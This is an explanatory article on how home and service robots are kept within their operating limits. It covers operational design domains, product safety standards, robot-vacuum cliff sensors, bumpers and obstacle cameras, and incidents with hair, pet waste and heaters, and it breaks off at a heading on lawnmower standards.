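# How deployed home and service robots are kept within their operating limits

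## What an operating envelope is and where robot products record it

A service robot is a machine that does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. Examples include robot vacuums, robotic lawnmowers, robotic carts that carry linen and medicine around hospitals, and small delivery robots that drive along sidewalks. The most familiar is the robot vacuum, a low disc on wheels that drives itself around a home, sweeps up dust and returns to a dock to recharge.

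To do that safely, the robot needs a flat floor with door sills low enough for its small wheels. Its downward-facing sensors have to be able to detect where the floor ends, such as at a staircase. Cords, socks and puddles have to be out of the way. Nobody should be lying in its path, because the machine is only about ten centimetres high and its spinning brush could catch their hair or fingers. Most homes usually meet most of these conditions. Owners take care of the rest by tidying up and closing doors, usually without thinking of this as a safety measure.

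Together these conditions form the robot's operating envelope, the places, conditions and ways of working in which it is safe and useful. The envelope exists even if nobody has written it down. For example, if a vacuum's sensors cannot distinguish a black rug from a stairwell, the robot will stop at the edge of the rug, so black rugs lie outside its envelope even if the manufacturer never tested one.

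### The written version: the operational design domain

Engineers who work on automated cars call a written statement of such conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. The April 2021 edition of J3016, the vocabulary standard published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function" (SAE International, 2021). These can include restrictions by environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle operates only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. In another, a truck collects parts at a sea port and takes them, by day and along prescribed roads, to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

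Writing down the operating conditions lets a manufacturer test against them. According to *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guidance page on the safety of autonomous systems, the manufacturer then has to show that the vehicle drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state, either by returning control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A manufacturer that cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions and try again.

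The edge of an ODD is not always sharp. SAE International describes a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane markings. Where the markings are worn over a short stretch, the system can use a digital map or follow the car in front. If the markings stay hidden for longer, it alerts the person in the car to take over.

An operating envelope is a fact about a machine, while an ODD is a document about what its makers intended, so the ODD can be narrower or wider than the envelope. A cautious company may restrict a vehicle to daylight even though it would also manage well at night. A company that has overlooked something may list a condition in which the vehicle fails, and a crash can then happen inside the ODD but outside the envelope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats the ODD as an expression of design intent. In 2021 it proposed a companion document,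 the "operating envelope specification", which gives a structured description of the driving environment.

Documentation for road vehicles is becoming more extensive. An international specification, *Road Vehicles*, sets a format for ODDs and a shared taxonomy of the conditions they cover. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent governments a draft regulation on the approval of automated driving systems. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. According to UN News (2026), the new UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance after deployment and to fit them with data storage.

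Service robots have much less of this. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested three of them between 2023 and 2025: a park cleaner, a cleaner for pedestrian underpasses and an assistant in a public library. They found no accepted standard for measuring such robots in everyday public places, so a panel of specialists had to write the pass and fail criteria itself. A buyer of a robot vacuum is in a weaker position than that panel and has to look in several places to find the product's limits.

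### Where a limit can sit

Some limits come from the robot's physical design. An ordinary robot vacuum cannot climb stairs, so no software fault can take it upstairs.

Other limits are built into the sensors. A robotic lawnmower has a lift sensor that stops the blades when somebody picks the machine up. This works only if the sensor reacts early enough, and engineers disagree about how early that is.

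A limit can also be a boundary on a map. The American-Norwegian company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, 1X promises that owners can mark areas such as a bedroom or bathroom as forbidden. This protects their privacy, but it also means NEO will not clean a bathroom they have marked.

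A robot's safety and usefulness may depend partly on the building it works in. In 2025, the carmaker BMW ran a ten-month pilot with a humanoid robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW's own account, as summarised in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, mentions additional safety barriers and partitions as well as better 5G coverage. These changes to the factory helped make the robot safe and useful, but they would not move with it to another site.

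A city permit can legally restrict a company's sidewalk delivery robots to certain districts, even if the robots are physically able to operate elsewhere.

Some operating limits depend on whether the robot or a remote person is in control. According to SMARTmania, an owner who wants NEO to do a chore it has not learned can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot through the task with a virtual-reality headset.

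Finally, manufacturers record operating limits in the manual and on the product's labels. BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British edition of the European standard for robotic lawnmowers, contains signs warning people to keep a safe distance from the mower while it is running and not to ride on it. Warnings work only if people follow them, so safety engineers rank them below changes to the design.

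One hazard often has limits in several of these places at once. At the top of a staircase, a robot vacuum has its downward-facing sensors, the owner may have drawn a forbidden zone on the map, there may be a stair gate, and the manual probably mentions stairs. These safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, so a single mishap rarely defeats all of them. Dust can cover a sensor, the map may no longer match the house, a visitor may leave the gate open, and the owner may not have read the manual. However, having several safeguards also makes the operating envelope hard to determine from the product, because no one component contains all of it.

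### Kinetic energy and contact force

How much a failed limit matters depends on what the robot does to a person when it reaches them, and two physical quantities describe most of that effect.

Kinetic energy is the energy that a body has because it is moving. It equals half the mass times the square of the speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

Kinetic energy is in joules when mass is in kilograms and speed is in metres per second. For example, a 3.5 kg robot vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace, would have a kinetic energy of ½ × 3.5 × 0.3², or about 0.16 J. A 100-gram apple has the same energy after falling 16 centimetres. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so doubling the vacuum's speed would quadruple its energy to about 0.63 J, while doubling its mass would only double it.

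Contact force is the push between the robot and whatever it touches, measured in newtons. One newton is roughly the weight of that same apple. The average force equals the robot's kinetic energy divided by its stopping distance, so a more abrupt stop produces a larger force. If the vacuum's bumper gives way by one centimetre, 0.16 J produces an average force of about 16 N. If the bumper and shin together yield by only a millimetre, the average force is about 160 N and the peak is higher. Soft covers and sprung bumpers therefore reduce the force without changing the robot's speed or mass.

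The calculation treats the collision as a single knock, but a robot whose motors keep running goes on pressing, and a hand caught between the robot and a wall feels the drive force until they stop. It also ignores shape, although the same force does far more harm through an edge than through a flat panel. Finally, it includes only the kinetic energy of the whole machine's movement, while the dangerous energy in a lawnmower is in the blades. The standard that BSI published has an annex on calculating the kinetic energy of pivoting cutting elements.

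Two-legged robots have another source of energy, their height. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles for humanoid robots, calls gravity their "defining operational risk". This affects what a safe state can be. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe end of an interrupted car journey, when the vehicle is stable and stopped. A robot vacuum reaches that state when its motors lose power, but a robot that has to balance may fall over.

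### What a product safety standard does

A product safety standard is a published set of technical requirements for a kind of product, along with the tests that show whether a given model meets them. Committees write these standards, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, any member body interested in the subject may send representatives to the committee. SAE International relies on more than 9,000 volunteer engineers and other professionals, according to the foreword of ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint version of J3016. The foreword also calls use of the document "entirely voluntary".

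Voluntary standards can still have legal effect. The European committee for electrical standards, CENELEC, approved the lawnmower standard in December 2014 under a mandate from the European Commission, and complying with it is one accepted way for a manufacturer to meet the essential safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. The numbers in a standard are a committee's judgement of how much risk is acceptable, and national committees can disagree. The British committee voted against the text because it considered the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates excessive. As a member of CENELEC, BSI still had to publish the standard, and it recorded the objection in the foreword.

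Machinery standards form three tiers. Type A standards set out principles for all machines; the main one, ISO 12100, describes how to assess and reduce risk. Type B standards treat one aspect of safety across many machines, such as how reliable a stop function has to be. A type C standard covers a single kind of machine, in this case robotic battery-powered lawnmowers. Where a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for machines built to it.

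For many robots, type C standards are the closest thing to a public record of their operating envelope, though readers have to infer the envelope from the tests. The lawnmower standard has a foot probe, a finger probe, an impact test and an enclosure for measuring thrown objects. These suggest that the committee expected feet and fingers near the blades and stones in the grass. The standard covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use that the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour.

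Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that most standards for industrial robots and vehicles apply to healthy adults of working age who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace, and cover harm to one person at a time. A park or an underpass also has children and elderly people who know nothing of the robot's risks and may be unable to get out of its way. A robot can therefore fully meet an industrial standard and still be outside its operating envelope on a public path, just because of who is there.

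### General-purpose robots in ordinary homes

These distinctions have become pressing because companies now sell general-purpose home robots, which do many different tasks and usually have arms and control software that has learned from data. 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025. Market Business News gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. It predicts that the first jobs for such machines will be low-intensity ones, perhaps around the home.

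The software is also improving. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general AI models matched or beat purpose-trained robot controllers on many benchmarks. Unfamiliar homes remain difficult. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had not trained in, and they completed 56% of the household tasks, according to company results published in September 2026 and reported by Market Business News. A version without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The gain is large, but the figures are the company's own, and they measure whether the robot finished the task, not how safely it failed in the other 44%.

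A robot vacuum's operating envelope could fit on one page because the robot does one thing. For a robot meant to do any chore, the envelope changes with the chore, since carrying hot oil across a kitchen is riskier than carrying towels across it at the same speed. 1X has already had to set a limit based on the task rather than the place. SMARTmania reports that its NEO robot will arrive with cooking blocked entirely.

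Five million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by Market Business News, but experience with them is less useful for home and service robots than that number suggests. Industrial robots work mostly among staff who know them, and often behind fences. Evidence about robots among toddlers, pets, visitors and people asleep on the carpet comes mainly from vacuums, mowers and other machines with one job and a narrow operating envelope.

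## Cliff sensors and bumpers on robot vacuums

Robot vacuums rely on two cheap devices to stay where they can work safely. Cliff sensors on the underside detect drops such as stairs before the wheels reach them, and a front bumper detects walls and furniture on contact.

In *Robot obstacle detection system*, a patent owned by iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, Jones (2003) set out what a cliff sensor had to do. The robot needed to cross anything less than 5/8 of an inch (16 mm) high or deep, such as an extension cord, the edge of a rug or a door threshold, and to turn away from anything larger. The robot also had to run on a battery and sell at a consumer price. Jones considered the existing alternatives, such as sonar, too complex, too expensive or both.

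His sensor works in five steps:

1. A light-emitting diode (LED) shines a narrow beam of infrared light at the floor, flickering several thousand times a second.
2. The floor reflects some of the light.
3. A detector near the LED picks up the reflection. Its circuit responds only to light that flickers at the right rate, which helps to screen out sunlight, fluorescent lamps and remote controls.
4. The circuit compares the strength of the signal with a fixed threshold. If the signal is above the threshold, the robot drives on.
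5. If the signal is below the threshold, the robot turns away.

Jones put three or more cliff sensors along the front of the robot's underside, and the robot turns away if any of them stops detecting the floor.

Because the robot treats a missing signal as a drop, most faults make it stop unnecessarily. A burnt-out LED or a dusty lens leaves the detector dark, so the robot halts on safe floor. This is a nuisance, but if the robot treated darkness as floor, a burnt-out LED could let it drive down the stairs.

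### Why a lower floor returns no signal

The simplest cliff sensor points its LED and detector straight down. Jones saw that a white surface far below can return as much light as a black surface close by, so a pale stair could produce the same reading as a dark floor.

He solved this by tilting the LED and the detector towards each other, so that the beam and the detector's field of view cross where the floor should be. Imagine a torch and a cardboard tube fixed above a table, both leaning inwards, so that the torch lights exactly the patch of table visible through the tube. If somebody lowers the table, the lit patch and the visible patch move in opposite directions until the tube shows only unlit table, however bright the torch is.

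The patent's dimensions make it possible to calculate where this happens. In one version the LED and the detector sit in small tubes 31.24 mm apart. Each tube leans 30 degrees from the vertical and has a cone of light or vision 20 degrees wide, so the steeper edge of each cone is 20 degrees from the vertical. The lit patch and the visible patch separate at the depth h where

2 × h × tan 20° = 31.24 mm

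This gives h = 42.9 mm below the tubes. The tubes sit 13.8 mm above the robot's underside, so the overlap ends about 29 mm below the underside, which matches the figure in the patent. If the wheels hold the underside half an inch (12.7 mm) above the floor, the sensor stops detecting the floor once the floor drops by about 16 mm, almost exactly the 5/8 inch that the robot must be able to cross. For another version, Jones gives a stricter limit of 0.393 inches, or 10 mm.

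A real stair is far beyond either limit. On a step 18 cm down, the lit patch and the visible patch would be about 12 cm apart, so it would hardly matter if the step were white.

Colour still has some effect near the limit, because the signal depends roughly on the floor's reflectivity multiplied by the overlap. Jones set the threshold so that the darkest available floor material would just exceed it at full overlap. If that material reflects 5% of the infrared light and a white floor reflects 80%, the white floor stays above the threshold until only a sixteenth of the overlap remains. In one of Jones's examples, the overlap falls from complete to zero over about 11 mm, so the warning would come roughly 10 mm later on the white floor than on the darkest one, a small distance compared with the height of a stair.

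### The black-carpet error

Crossing the beams keeps the sensor from mistaking a bright floor that is too low for a safe one, but it does not help with a floor at the right height that reflects almost nothing. Although Jones wanted a sensor unaffected by differences in reflectivity, his threshold depended on the darkest floor material available to the designers, and some people own darker carpets. If a carpet reflects 2% and the threshold corresponds to 5%, the sensor gives the same reading as it would over a stairwell.

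iRobot has acknowledged this publicly. In The Verge's *Need to trap a Roomba?* (2021), Ben Kehoe, a research scientist at the company, explains that with dark black carpet there is no reflected light and so "it looks like a cliff!" He was responding to a video that Dmitry Krotov, a researcher at IBM, had shared on Twitter. As *Need to trap a Roomba?* describes it, a Roomba rolled around inside a rectangular pattern on a rug and would not cross the lines.

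A false alarm usually leaves a rug dirty, but it can also strand the robot. In *Roomba Mod*, an owner describes a robot that mistook the black areas of a new carpet for cliffs. It turned away, met more black and eventually stalled with a request to be moved. *Roomba 675 Error 6 Quick Fix with Foil* describes a similar case in which dark patches on a carpet stopped the robot from working at all.

With the illustrative figures above, lowering the threshold to 2% would let the sensor accept the black carpet as floor and would delay the warning on a white floor by only a fraction of a millimetre more. But a fainter signal is harder to separate from electrical noise and stray infrared light, and better components cost more. This fits Kehoe's account that iRobot's newer models no longer had the problem, but that it had taken years to make the sensor robust at an acceptable cost.

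The main evidence that iRobot has solved the black carpet problem is a statement by a man who worked for the company. *Roomba i7 Teardown* (2018) found that the i7 still used infrared emitters and receivers to detect cliffs. Its author had heard that black carpet was no longer a problem for this model but had none to test it on.

### False alarms and falls

A designer who cannot eliminate both kinds of error has good reason to prefer false alarms. Let p be the probability that a weak signal comes from a real drop. Stopping is the better choice whenever

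p × (cost of a fall) > (1 − p) × (cost of an unnecessary stop)

If a fall is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a drop ahead is above about 0.2%. A robot that approaches the top of the stairs ten times a day does so 3,650 times a year, so a sensor that detected the drop 99.9% of the time would still allow three or four falls a year.

A robot vacuum's low speed also no longer protects people once it falls. The 3.5 kg vacuum from the earlier example has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy as it crosses a room. At the top of a staircase 2.6 metres high, it has about 89 joules of potential energy relative to the floor below, more than 500 times as much. It would lose some of this energy on each step as it tumbled, but it could still hit a child standing at the bottom.

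False alarms from cliff sensors reduce safety because some owners respond by covering the sensors, which may leave the robot unable to detect drops.

The patent reports no trials that measured how often an intact sensor misses a real drop, but the design gives reasons to expect few misses. Sunlight at the top of the stairs is one possible cause. Jones's circuit should ignore steady light, and if sunlight overwhelmed the detector, the flickering signal would disappear and the robot would stop. An infrared source flickering at the same rate would be more dangerous, because it could imitate a reflection from the floor. Glossy floors are a smaller concern, because the LED and the detector sit at equal angles and the sensor works with both mirror-like and matt surfaces. The website Explain That Stuff claims that a Roomba "never falls over" at stairs, which is more than the optics can guarantee.

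After detecting an edge, the robot must stop before its front wheels or centre of gravity pass over it, so a heavier or faster robot needs sensors further ahead of the wheels, or better brakes. A wet or dusty floor lengthens the stopping distance without affecting the sensor reading.

### Measuring distance, and using cameras

Jones described several variants that cost more. One uses lenses to focus the LED and the detector on the same small spot, so the signal falls quickly as the floor moves out of focus. Another replaces the LED with a laser, which produces a very small spot but suits products where cost matters less. Both depend on brightness, so a sufficiently black carpet remains a problem.

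A time-of-flight sensor instead measures distance by emitting a pulse of light and timing its reflection. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so an 18 cm step lengthens the round trip by about 1.2 billionths of a second. The colour of the floor does not change the speed of light, so this sensor has an advantage on dark rugs.

A time-of-flight cliff sensor still needs some light to reflect back from the floor. Black carpet makes the measurement noisier, and if the detector receives no light, the robot must either stop or drive on. A polished surface can deflect the pulse away from the detector, or return it by a longer route that makes the floor appear lower than it is. The timing electronics cost more than a simple LED and detector, and a robot needs several sensors to cover its front edge.

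A camera can detect a staircase from across the room, early enough for the robot to plan a route around it. But it needs light, a clean lens and a processor to interpret the image, and in a single picture a flat black rug can look much like a hole. A forward-facing camera may also be unable to show the floor directly beneath the robot's front edge. When Jones applied for his patent in 2001, he considered robots with vision too complex and expensive for consumers, and thought they used too much power. Cameras have become much cheaper since, but they are most useful for early warning, with a downward-facing sensor still checking the floor at the last moment.

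### Bumpers and contact

The bumper is a plastic shell across the front of the robot. When it hits an obstacle such as a table leg, it moves back a few millimetres and presses a switch or, in some designs, blocks a beam of light. The robot then stops, backs away or turns, and heads in another direction.

In the "random bounce" mode that Jones describes, the robot covers a room by driving straight until it touches something, turning by a random amount and driving straight again. This routine contact is acceptable only because the robot is light and slow. According to Explain that Stuff, the Roomba also has a forward infrared sensor that slows it down near obstacles. Halving the speed before contact removes three-quarters of the kinetic energy.

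Jones reused his crossed beams to help the robot follow walls, turning the sensor sideways so that the beam and the field of view crossed where the wall should be. He reversed the rule for this sensor, so a reflection makes the robot turn away and no reflection makes it turn back towards the wall. If the wall is very dark or the LED has failed, the robot will probably hit the wall, and the bumper will stop it. The robot can keep going without a signal here because a mistake does little harm, but the same rule would be reckless at a staircase, where the robot could fall.

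A bumper detects only objects that push back hard enough to press its switch. An empty paper cup may slide along in front of it, and a shelf just above the bumper can wedge the robot in place without triggering it. Making the bumper more sensitive reduces the force on whatever it hits, but thick carpet and vibration can then trigger it.

A robot that reverses after its bumper hits a chair near the stairs may back towards the drop, which cliff sensors along its front edge cannot detect. The robot in one of Jones's examples avoids this problem by only driving forwards. Robots that do reverse need either cliff sensors at the back or a reverse movement short enough to keep them on floor they have just crossed.

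### What the vacuum cleaner standard covers

The main international safety standard for household vacuum cleaners is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60335-2-2. A 2006 amendment added robots to its scope as "automatic battery-powered cleaners". It defined them as vacuum cleaners that operate without human control only within a defined perimeter, a pre-programmed area or an area that the appliance itself controls. The definition does not specify what keeps the robot within those bounds.

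For tests under normal operation, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2019) requires the robot to be placed on a carpet inside a 1.5 by 1.5 metre frame. The frame limits where the robot can go, so the test runs its motors and brushes without exposing it to a drop. The standard generally does not account for children playing with the appliance.

The IEC published a new edition of the standard in July 2026. Its list of significant changes includes a test that overloads the brush and wheel motors of robotic cleaners, and new or clearer requirements for power cords, docking stations and remote operation. The list does not mention stairs, edges or cliff sensors, so drops were not among the main revisions, though the standard may still contain an older requirement covering them.

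A general safety duty may cover falls in any case. *技術基準との整合確認書*, a conformity check from Japan's economy ministry (METI), summarises clause 4 of the Japanese version of the standard. Under that clause, the appliance must work safely, without endangering people or its surroundings, even when users are careless in ways that are likely in normal use. A robot that regularly fell down stairs would probably not meet this requirement, although the clause does not specify a type of sensor or a maximum number of missed edges.

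IEC/ASTM's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020), the separate standard for testing how well household robots clean, states that it is not concerned with safety requirements, so buyers won't find a safety threshold there either. The draft standard for larger commercial floor-cleaning machines, *Automatische Bodenbehandlungsmaschinen für den gewerblichen Gebrauch*, does include detailed requirements for obstacle detection. These machines operate in shops and public buildings, around people who did not choose to have a robot there.

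## Pet waste, cords, hair and people lying on the floor

Engineers designed early robot vacuums with stairs, walls and door sills in mind. Some other hazards, such as long hair, dog mess, charging cables and electric heaters, became widely known only once people used the robots at home.

### A woman asleep in Changwon

In early 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, started her robot vacuum and lay down on the floor for a nap. The robot pulled in the ends of her hair. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) quotes the woman, Mrs Ryu, as saying that she looked for the power switch "but the machine kept running". She called the emergency services from the floor. One of the four firefighters who came said that so much hair had gone into the robot that they could not take it apart without proper equipment. Ryu lost some hair but was not seriously hurt.

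Press reports differ on the date of the incident. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) gives 3 January, while the photograph of the rescue on the CBS News page is dated 3 February. According to a Korea Bizwire story quoted by Cult of Mac, the robot stopped one to two minutes after it took in the hair.

The robot's sensors probably registered nothing unusual, because hair does not press a bumper and a few strands on the floor do not stop a cliff sensor from receiving its reflection. The fire service presumed that the robot had treated the hair as debris. This is plausible and does not require a malfunction, since vacuums are meant to pick up loose hair. The robot could not detect that this hair was attached to someone until the brush pulled on it.

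By then it may be too late to stop. The surface of a brush 4 cm across that turns ten times a second moves at π × 0.04 × 10, or about 1.3 m/s, so it would wind in 30 cm of hair in about a quarter of a second. A robot vacuum is normally safe once its motors lose power, but Ryu's robot had stopped and she still could not free herself. For this hazard, a safe state also requires some way to release the hair.

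Some early reports blamed the wrong company. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, called the robot a Roomba, and the article was later updated with iRobot's denial. McGrath (2015), in *Disaster strikes when woman falls asleep on the floor*, quotes a longer statement in which iRobot added that a Roomba's cleaning system switches off when the robot is not on the ground. That feature protects someone who picks the robot up, but Ryu's robot stayed on the ground. None of these reports identifies the real manufacturer, so it is unclear whether the accident led to any change in the product.

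The accident also exposed a cultural assumption that people rest on furniture. According to CBS News, middle-aged and elderly South Koreans often prefer to rest on the hard floor at home, and Western mattresses and bed frames became widely available there only in the 1990s. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* makes the same point about Japan. People elsewhere may be on the floor too, such as toddlers or an elderly person who has fallen and cannot get up. Ryu was able to reach a phone, but someone who has fallen may not be.

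### Pet waste

In August 2016, a Facebook post by Jesse Newton, a dog owner in Arkansas, made another hazard, pet waste, famous. ABC13's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016) recounts that his puppy soiled the living room after the family went to bed, and that the Roomba started its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m. and spread the waste across the home. Newton discovered the mess when his four-year-old son woke at 3 a.m. NBC New York reported that the trail was 25 feet (7.6 metres) long and that the post was shared more than 200,000 times.

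An iRobot spokesman said of such accidents, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot," in a Guardian interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People’s Homes*. He advised owners of dogs likely to make such a mess not to schedule the robot, and said iRobot did not yet have a solution. Another owner told the newspaper it had happened to her five to ten times in two years.

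Running a robot vacuum by day does not reliably keep it out of pet waste. *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop* (Metz) describes how Chantelle Darby's Roomba spread dog mess through most of her home one night in 2014. She and her husband threw the robot away, bought another and ran it during the day, but eventually the same thing happened.

Soft pet waste may not push back hard enough to trigger a robot vacuum's bumper, and even if it does, the robot has already touched it. The waste then sticks to the wheels and brushes. The robot would do little damage if it stopped there, but it is designed to cover the whole floor, so it spreads the waste as it moves.

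iRobot spent more than five years considering ways to detect waste, its chief executive Colin Angle told Metz, including sensors that detect odour. It eventually chose a camera, once it had become realistic to fit enough computing power inside the robot. The result was the Roomba j7+, which went on sale in 2021 for $850 with a self-emptying dock. In its launch announcement, iRobot promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste, and named the offer the Pet Owner Official Promise, or P.O.O.P.

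The terms of iRobot's promise were narrower than its slogan. The version for the United Kingdom and eight other European countries covered solid waste from cats and dogs for one year after purchase. It did not cover runny waste, vomit, hairballs, waste from other animals, carpet damage or cleaning. Owners had to send photographs of the soiled robot. The promise moved part of the cost of a failure to iRobot, which suggests the company expected few failures, but it did not include a detection rate.

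### How the camera recognises an obstacle

The camera sends pictures to an image classifier, software that sorts them into a fixed set of categories, or classes. Developers train a classifier on many example pictures, each labeled with the correct class. The software predicts a class for each picture, compares it with the label and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After enough examples, it can usually classify new pictures if they resemble the training pictures.

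iRobot had to create many of its training examples of pet waste. Angle told Metz that the company bought all the realistic joke-shop waste it could find online, then made hundreds of models from Play-Doh, painted them brown and photographed them from different angles and in different light. Staff also photographed their own pets' waste. The variety matters because a classifier trained only on pictures from one office might learn to recognise the office carpet instead of the waste.

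iRobot's patent *Image capture devices for autonomous mobile robots and related systems and methods* describes a home robot whose classifier estimates how likely it is that an obstacle lies ahead. The robot starts to avoid the object when this likelihood reaches a threshold, or when the object comes within a set distance. The owner can raise the sensitivity to make the robot turn away sooner, or lower it to let the robot clean more of the floor.

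If a robot stays 5 cm away from a coiled cable that is 10 cm across, it leaves a circle of about 310 square centimetres uncleaned. At 20 cm, the circle grows to about 1,960 square centimetres, more than six times as large. The extra distance gives some protection against errors in judging where the cable is, but an owner who keeps finding dirty patches may choose a lower setting.

Roombas now on sale put a temporary keep-out zone around each object they recognise, according to iRobot's support page *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review*. Owners can also let the robot send them photographs of the obstacles. In *Image Review Help*, iRobot advises owners to mark a sock or a charging cord as temporary, so that the robot tries the area again next time, and to give a power strip a permanent keep-out zone. Consumer Reports notes that the j7 sends these pictures only after it has finished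 mapping the home.

A small light on the front of the robot helps the camera pick out objects, but iRobot warns that the light is not bright enough for the robot to run in the dark. So a j7 on Newton's schedule would have needed somebody to leave the lights on overnight. On the j series and the Combo 10 Max, object recognition is also off while the robot makes its first map, so the owner has to clear away cords and pet waste beforehand.

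A reviewer can test the camera by putting fake waste in the robot's path, but a short test proves little. If the robot fails to avoid the waste with probability m on each run, it will pass n runs in a row with probability

(1 − m)ⁿ

A robot that hits the waste in about 26% of runs still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Ten straight successes are therefore reasonable evidence only that the robot hits the waste less than about a quarter of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes, across different floors, lighting and shapes of waste. Even at a 1% failure rate, a home where the robot came across waste once a week would have an accident about every two years.

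Better recognition requires pictures from real homes, and collecting them has harmed people's privacy. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that workers who labelled such pictures shared at least 15 of them in social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and others showed a minor. iRobot ended its contract with the labelling company, Scale AI, shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures. iRobot now tells customers that it cannot view their obstacle photographs unless they contribute them to its image database, and that it deletes the rest after 30 days.

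### Cords and rug tassels

Cords cause more stoppages than pet waste. Angle told Metz that Roombas got caught on power cords more often than on any other obstacle. A thin cord lies below the bumper, and the brush can lift a loose one and wind it in.

A robot without a camera can detect the tangle from the current in its brush motor. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, and this voltage disappears when the brush jams. The current is

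I = (V − k × ω) / R

where V is the battery voltage, ω is the motor's speed, k is a constant for the motor and R is the resistance of its windings. For example, take a 14-volt battery, a resistance of 4 ohms and an opposing voltage of 12 volts at normal speed. The motor draws 0.5 amps while the brush turns freely and 3.5 amps when it jams. Heat in the windings depends on the square of the current, so it rises 49-fold, from 1 watt to 49. The robot has to cut the power quickly to save the motor. Some robots then run the brush backwards for a few turns, which can release a loose cord.

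Stopping the brush when its motor current gets too high works less well for hair on somebody's head. Thick carpet also slows the brush and raises the current, so the cut-off has to be high enough to let the robot clean carpet. Below that level, the brush can keep pulling the person's hair. Reversing the brush may not help if the hair has wrapped over itself, and could pull in more from the other side.

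It is safer to keep the brush from catching anything in the first place. An iRobot patent describes a robot that uses its camera to find a rug's tassels and corners and chooses a path onto the rug that avoids them. If it has to cross tassels on the way off, it drives in the direction they lie. The robot can also slow or stop its brush while crossing the edge, then speed it up again on the rug. The slower or stopped brush picks up less dirt at the edge but is less likely to catch the fringe.

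### Heaters that slide

A robot vacuum can also be dangerous because of what it moves. In February 2019, the Tokyo Fire Department warned of two fires in which robot vacuums had pushed electric heaters against something flammable. In the first, in December 2018, the heater had been 50 cm from a sofa. The resident came back from downstairs to find the two touching and on fire. The second fire burned 20 square metres of a flat while the resident was out and the robot was running on a timer. Neither fire hurt anyone.

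The department then tested a robot from the same manufacturer on a wooden floor. The robot pushed the heater along and sometimes turned it, so objects beside or behind the heater could also catch fire. It also caught the power cord and dragged the heater by it. The department advised owners to unplug electric heaters before letting a robot vacuum run automatically.

This could have happened even with a working bumper. On a smooth wooden floor, a 2 kg heater may slide under a push of about 6 newtons, and if the bumper's switch needs more force than that, the robot keeps pushing. Even a more sensitive bumper may let the robot nudge the heater a little each time it comes back. The robot's speed and weight would hardly matter, because the heat comes from an appliance the owner left on.

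### Objects on the list and off it

A bumper responds the same way to a table leg and a suitcase, without identifying either. A classifier can identify soft or flat objects before the robot touches them, but its makers can vouch for it only on the classes they have trained it on and tested. Ebrahimi Afrouzi and Mehrnia (2019) call their set of reference images an "object dictionary" in *Obstacle recognition method for autonomous robots*, a patent owned by AI Incorporated.

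iRobot publishes its list of classes for each model. The j7 and several other models have ten: cords, pet waste, socks, shoes, fabrics, backpacks, pet toys, pet bowls, litter boxes, and cats and dogs. The j6 has only cords and pet waste, and models without a camera have none. The table compares this list with what a bumper is likely to do.

| On the floor | Likely effect of the bumper | On the j7's list? |
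|---|---|---|
| Table leg | Robot stops on contact | No |
| Sleeping dog | Robot stops on contact | Yes |
| Light electric heater | Robot may push it along | No |
| Power cord | Usually none | Yes |
| Solid dog waste | Little or none before the robot touches it | Yes |
| Vomit | None | No |
| Hair of a person lying down | None | No |

iRobot says that the robots will probably avoid other obstacles too. That is plausible, since a classifier might treat a long plait as a cord and steer around it. But it could also decide that the plait matches nothing it knows, and the owner has no way to tell in advance which will happen.

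The list can grow after purchase. When iRobot launched the j7+, it said that software updates would let the robot identify more kinds of obstacle, which would widen its operating limits without any change to the hardware. Hair and people are still not on the list, so anyone who naps on the floor, as Ryu did, has to switch the robot off first.

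## Blade, lift and collision rules for robotic lawnmowers

A robotic lawnmower has sharp blades that turn thousands of times a minute, and it often runs unattended on grass where children play barefoot. The rules for keeping people away from the blades come from the international standard IEC 60335-2-107 and its European version, EN 50636-2-107, which BSI publishes in Britain.

### Which edition applies

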